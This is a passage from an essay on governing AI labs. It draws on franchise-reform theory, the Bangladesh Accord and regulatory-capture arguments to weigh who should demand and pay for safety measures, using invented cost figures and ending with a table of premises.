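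Contracts can also make leaving harder, as the Bangladesh Accord did by requiring brands to keep buying from their main suppliers for two years. But brands could choose not to sign the Accord, and labs could likewise refuse to join a voluntary arrangement.

### Outsiders may not pay for what they demand

People who demand safety measures from a lab may pay almost nothing for them, unlike poor ratepayers in English towns. They therefore have less reason to hold down spending, but they may ask for too much.

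Suppose four safety measures cost a lab 10 each and would save the public 50, 20, 6 and 1 (the numbers are invented). If the lab gains nothing from them, it will adopt none. Outsiders who pay nothing will ask for all four. The best choice is to adopt only the first two, for a net gain of 50. Adopting all four brings a net gain of 37, which is still far better than leaving the choice to the lab. If outsiders also demanded four useless measures that cost 10 each, the net loss would be 3.

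Outsiders are therefore likely to help where a lab is neglecting valuable work, and to cause waste once that work is done. Giving a vote to those who pay, as Bangladesh's safety council does with factory owners, would restrain the outsiders. For labs, the equivalent might be seats for business customers and smaller developers. A delay also hurts the public, because people wait longer for a useful model, but this harm is easy to overlook when the danger is more vivid.

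### Some safety work benefits only its owner

Lizzeri and Persico's argument depends on there being a public good that politicians neglect. Some AI safety work is a public good of this kind, while some is closer to ordinary quality control. A lab already has good reason to stop its coding model from deleting customers' files, since those customers would leave. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers, or to publish a testing method that its rivals could use. Protecting a model from theft benefits both the lab and the public, because competitors can't copy the product and criminals can't use it as a dangerous tool. The same distinction may explain why the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution.

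A lab could raise its safety budget under public pressure and spend the extra money on things it would soon have bought anyway. Outsiders would achieve more by asking for work whose benefits the lab cannot keep to itself, such as shared incident reports, published methods and protection for people who are not customers. Disclosure rules can also turn private work into a public good, at least where publishing it would not help attackers.

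### Labs may welcome rules that hurt their rivals

In the franchise model, existing voters support reform because they miss out on favours and want the public good. A leading lab, by contrast, may support outside rules because they cost its competitors more than they cost the lab itself. Ayres and Braithwaite note that regulation can raise one company's profits by pushing a competitor out of the market.

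Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a compulsory audit costs every lab 20, whatever its size. A small lab with a profit of 15 closes. If a large lab then wins customers who bring it an extra profit of 30, it gains 10 overall, even if the audit makes nobody safer. The large lab's support for the audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit works. Cohere's chief executive made a similar accusation when he called the leading labs a cartel.

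A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. A strong audit requirement that suits OpenAI would still protect people, and OpenAI's support could help the law pass. The rule should be judged by whether it would still look worthwhile without its effect on rivals. Illinois exempted smaller developers from its audits, which reduced the risk that the law would help large companies by burdening smaller competitors.

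Smaller companies could also act as a check on favouritism by regulators. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest regulating only the dominant company in some industries, which would give its smaller competitors a strong incentive to expose any favours it received from the regulator. In AI, an exemption based on size alone would be risky, because a small company might train a dangerous model. Exempting less capable models instead would spare most small developers while keeping the most dangerous models regulated.

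### Which premises hold

| Premise of the franchise argument | At AI labs | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Favours must win over many people | Fails | Few outsiders have a say, though separate rights to sue would make capture more expensive |
| Every vote counts the same | Depends on design | Law can assign seats equally, but investors and suppliers keep other influence |
| Everyone values the same public good | Holds only in part | People broadly want to avoid a catastrophe but disagree about delays and lesser harms |
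| Voters can replace those in charge | Fails for the lab, depends on design for its directors | Who elects the board or its trustees |
| Promises are binding | Depends on design | Contracts and laws bind labs, but voluntary policies do not |
| Nobody can check how a voter voted | Fails | Auditors and advocates are visible, so they need independent funding and selection |
| Nobody can escape the result | Depends on design | The size of the market and whether the rules cover internal models |
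| Those who vote also pay | Mostly fails | Whether customers and smaller developers have seats too |
| There is a neglected public good to provide | Holds for much safety work | Whether the benefits reach people outside the lab |
| Insiders gain from giving others a say | Holds for some labs | Whether they gain from greater safety or from weaker rivals |
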